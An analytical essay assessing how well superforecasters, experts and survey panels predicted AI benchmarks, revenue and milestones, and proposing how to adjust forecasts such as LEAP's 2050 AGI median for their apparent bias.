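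The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Shifting all the tournament's forecasts toward faster progress, to correct for its caution about AI, would have made the climate forecasts worse.

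### Older records disagree about who was worse

Similar underestimates appeared before and after the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They guessed too low, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. In the tournament, forecasters underpredicted more than experts, so an organiser can't tell from these results which group to trust on AI. An August 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence reviewed several measures and concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

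The pattern of underestimation is weaker in slightly older forecasts. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers about six years later, and its first overall impression was that the experts had got the pace "just right". That assessment depends more on judgement than a comparison of benchmark scores would, because it is harder to determine whether milestones like these have been met. Still, it is a reason not to assume that experts always underestimate AI progress.

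### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

The people who answered AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025 were quite unlike the tournament's superforecasters. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior, with very short timelines. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media.

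The last column of the table, calculated from the published medians, divides the change the median respondent expected by the change that happened. A score of 100% is a perfect forecast, and anything lower is an underestimate. The calculation measures change in log-odds for the percentage benchmarks and in logarithms for revenue and public concern.

| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change / actual change |
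|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 66% |
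| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 454% |

The geometric mean of the last column across the five benchmarks is 93%, so the forecasts had hardly any overall bias, which is much better than the tournament's result. However, the respondents had opted in to a survey run by an organisation that takes short timelines seriously, and they were forecasting one year ahead and could see recent scores.

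Two of the errors had causes other than a wrong view of AI. On Cybench, some respondents were forecasting what companies would report, and they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. About a month later, OpenAI's audit found bad tests in at least 16% of the problems. Models can pass some of those problems anyway, but a forecast of 88% may have been more reasonable than it looks.

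The largest miss was on revenue, which respondents underestimated. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated baseline, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for at most about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents who explained their forecasts had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

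The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, but dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be resolved. The average Brier score for the three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but three related questions are too few to draw any conclusions.

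By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. The median respondent expected it to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 40%. Predicting no change would have been much more accurate. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number, which is plausible for a question near the end of a long survey. But some gave forecasts above 5% because they expected job losses or safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

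### Early results from LEAP

LEAP's short-range questions matter most here because the people who answered them have also given dates for AGI. Few of these questions have closed, but some of the median forecasts can already no longer match the outcomes.

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

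A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. But the question asks for the best score of any model, and if ten such models had independent results, at least one would solve five or more 39% of the time. Luck is still a poor explanation given a later figure from Todd, a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

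The panel's median forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's May figure, with more than seven months left, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median and nearly at the other two. The experts were shown a figure of 1.5 hours, so their median implies a doubling time of about seven months, slower than either of Kokotajlo's rates. Todd forecast 6 hours, close to what doubling every four months would give, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

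Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. Todd, who describes himself as more bullish than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems between the forecasts and the final scores, so the two don't refer to quite the same test, but the correction can't account for a gap that large.

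Most panelists expected AI to assist about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%. The panel may not have underestimated, though, because the forecasts started from a 2% baseline that LEAP later corrected to 4.1%. Doubling the corrected figure would have given about 8%, which is too high. Before counting an error against the panel, the organiser has to check that the outcome and the baseline came from the same measure.

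People sometimes dispute the outcome a forecast is scored against. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system's p-value was 0.41, which means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the models are being compared with human forecasts from two years earlier. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is valid. The dates LEAP panelists predicted can't be scored until someone decides whether the 2024 scores count.

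### Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 article is the broadest comparison to date. It covers about 18 months of forecasts and ranks the groups by how far they underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Some of Todd's best evidence is about revenue and mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026, AI appeared to have solved one, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of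 2027.

He is open about his own record, but he scores it himself. He counts three of his five formal LEAP forecasts as inside his ranges and two as much too low. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly or worse about one time in four. He also chose which of other people's forecasts to discuss after the results were in, so he may have favoured strikingly wrong ones, which make better reading. To his credit, he includes cases where caution was right. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

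The claim about company leaders is the hardest to check. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026), a critical blog post, lists three times when, according to headlines, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would automate software engineering within six months: March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. Allowing 18 months for the first prediction put its deadline in September 2026. Whether it came true depends on whether he meant that AI would write most of a company's code or that it would replace the company's engineers, and the headlines don't make that clear.

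A more formal forecast is still open. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from any AI company and explains why its author doubts it. If the forecast is stretched as Todd suggests, "powerful AI" could arrive as late as 2030 without contradicting him. Many people who think Anthropic is wildly overoptimistic would accept 2030. His rule may be true, but it allows for large errors, and these two forecasts neither confirm nor refute it.

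Many other public predictions can't be scored. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthony Aguirre's statement that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. The statement has a timeframe, but there is no clear way to tell whether it was wrong.

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is easier to grade because it makes numerical predictions. The project estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, so a development placed two years ahead would take about three. By October 2026, Todd was quoting a figure of 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It predicted annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. It also predicted that the leading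 company would be three to nine months ahead, but the project later estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The tournament's organisers found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about the long run. When they divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the groups gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each long-range risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A link would have been a reason to give more weight to the most accurate participants' long-range views.

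The participants who were accurate on short-run questions disagreed about the long run as much as the others did, so picking them out doesn't favour either side. We can't yet tell whether short-run skill predicts long-run skill, because nobody knows who is right about 2100.

The test also had little power to detect a relationship. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and lower risk estimates is 0.3, but lasting skill explains only 30% of the variation in scores on 38 questions and luck explains the rest. The expected correlation between scores and lower risk estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation of that size would be barely detectable.

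AI Digest's survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with a small, insignificant advantage for the later group. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about timelines if some of them think benchmarks have little to do with the abilities HLMI requires. In that case, even years of benchmark results won't resolve the disagreement about timelines.

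The evidence that forecasting skill lasts over months is better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, though extending that result to 25 years is a much bigger step.

In 2023, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few direct tests of that step. It used forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which would have their borders redrawn. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. This suggests that an AI panel can run a useful check now by testing whether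 its specialists beat its generalists on next year's questions. In the tournament, specialists did beat generalists on the AI outcomes, but four related questions are weak evidence. Borders and nuclear arsenals also rarely change, so they are easier to forecast from past rates than AI is.

Some researchers have argued that AI might be easier to forecast than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular" over long periods. Experts can extrapolate trends that steady, and the METR time horizon may be one. But extending it to AGI also requires knowing how long a time horizon AGI needs, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed for a narrower milestone from three years to one after trying a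 single model.

Past predictions of human-level AI give little reason to trust such forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed.

Forecasting that human-level AI is 20 years away, year after year, can be rational, because a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate would always give the same wait. With a median wait of 20 years, the chance of seeing nothing for 50 years is 0.5^2.5, or 18%, so half a century without human-level AI wouldn't refute the forecast. But such a forecast contains no information specific to its time. If people in 1965 and 2005 gave the same wait, forty years of evidence about AI apparently didn't affect their answers.

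Skill at one type of forecasting question doesn't always carry over to another, even when both cover the same period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, they did significantly worse.

The next substantial evidence will come in 2030, when another batch of the tournament's questions resolves, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score much worse than the experts (4.6 against 2.4 on a logarithmic score, where lower is better). If he hasn't, they will score slightly better (0.01 against 0.09).

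### How much to correct

So the panels have mostly been too slow on AI capabilities. What should a reader do with LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI?

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years late, but that error can't simply be subtracted from other forecasts. Moving the superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour METR time horizon at 80% success three years earlier would change it from 2028 to 2025, the year before they made the forecast.

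If forecasters have misjudged the speed of progress, it makes more sense to shorten each wait by the same proportion. The proportion should be modest, because the evidence comes from few independent questions. Suppose four related benchmarks advanced 1.6 times as fast as a panel expected, which is 0.47 on a logarithmic scale. Let a single benchmark's pace vary by 0.5 on that scale for reasons unrelated to the panel's bias. At 1.6 effective questions, the standard error is 0.5 / √1.6, or 0.4. If biases in such panels typically have a standard deviation of 0.3, the weight on the new evidence is

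> 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36

The best estimate of the bias is then 0.36 × 0.47 = 0.17, which means progress is about 1.18 times as fast as the panel thinks. If the benchmarks had been independent, the factor would have been 1.32.

The correction is larger if more of the wait depends on the kind of progress that benchmarks measure. If all of it does, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become about 20. If only half does, and the rest depends on something else, such as learning on the job or working with little supervision, they become 12 / 1.18 + 12, or about 22, and the corrected date would be 2048. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure nearly everything that matters will correct more, and the scores can't resolve that disagreement about AI.

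Even this correction may be too large for a recent forecast, because panelists read the news and many have already moved their dates. Todd reports that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his two main mistakes and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Applying his 2025 error to his 2026 forecasts would correct for the same mistakes twice. The organiser should estimate the bias from each panel's latest resolved questions and give older ones progressively less weight.

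The correction also has to match the subject. The same 421 people who underestimated revenue overestimated public concern, and the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress and greatly overestimated carbon capture. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes the same pattern in about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record therefore doesn't establish that forecasts on AI are accurate, nor does a bad record on benchmarks establish that a forecast of unemployment is wrong.

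Widening the distribution is often the better correction. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold that came within three years, partly because their median date was too late and partly because their distribution was too narrow. Raising the probability of early dates while leaving the late ones unchanged addresses both problems. For LEAP's AGI question, that could mean raising the overall probability by 2039 from 20% to 25% and keeping the probability by 2100 at 80%. An organiser who does this should publish the panel's original numbers next to the adjusted ones so that both can be scored in 2039.
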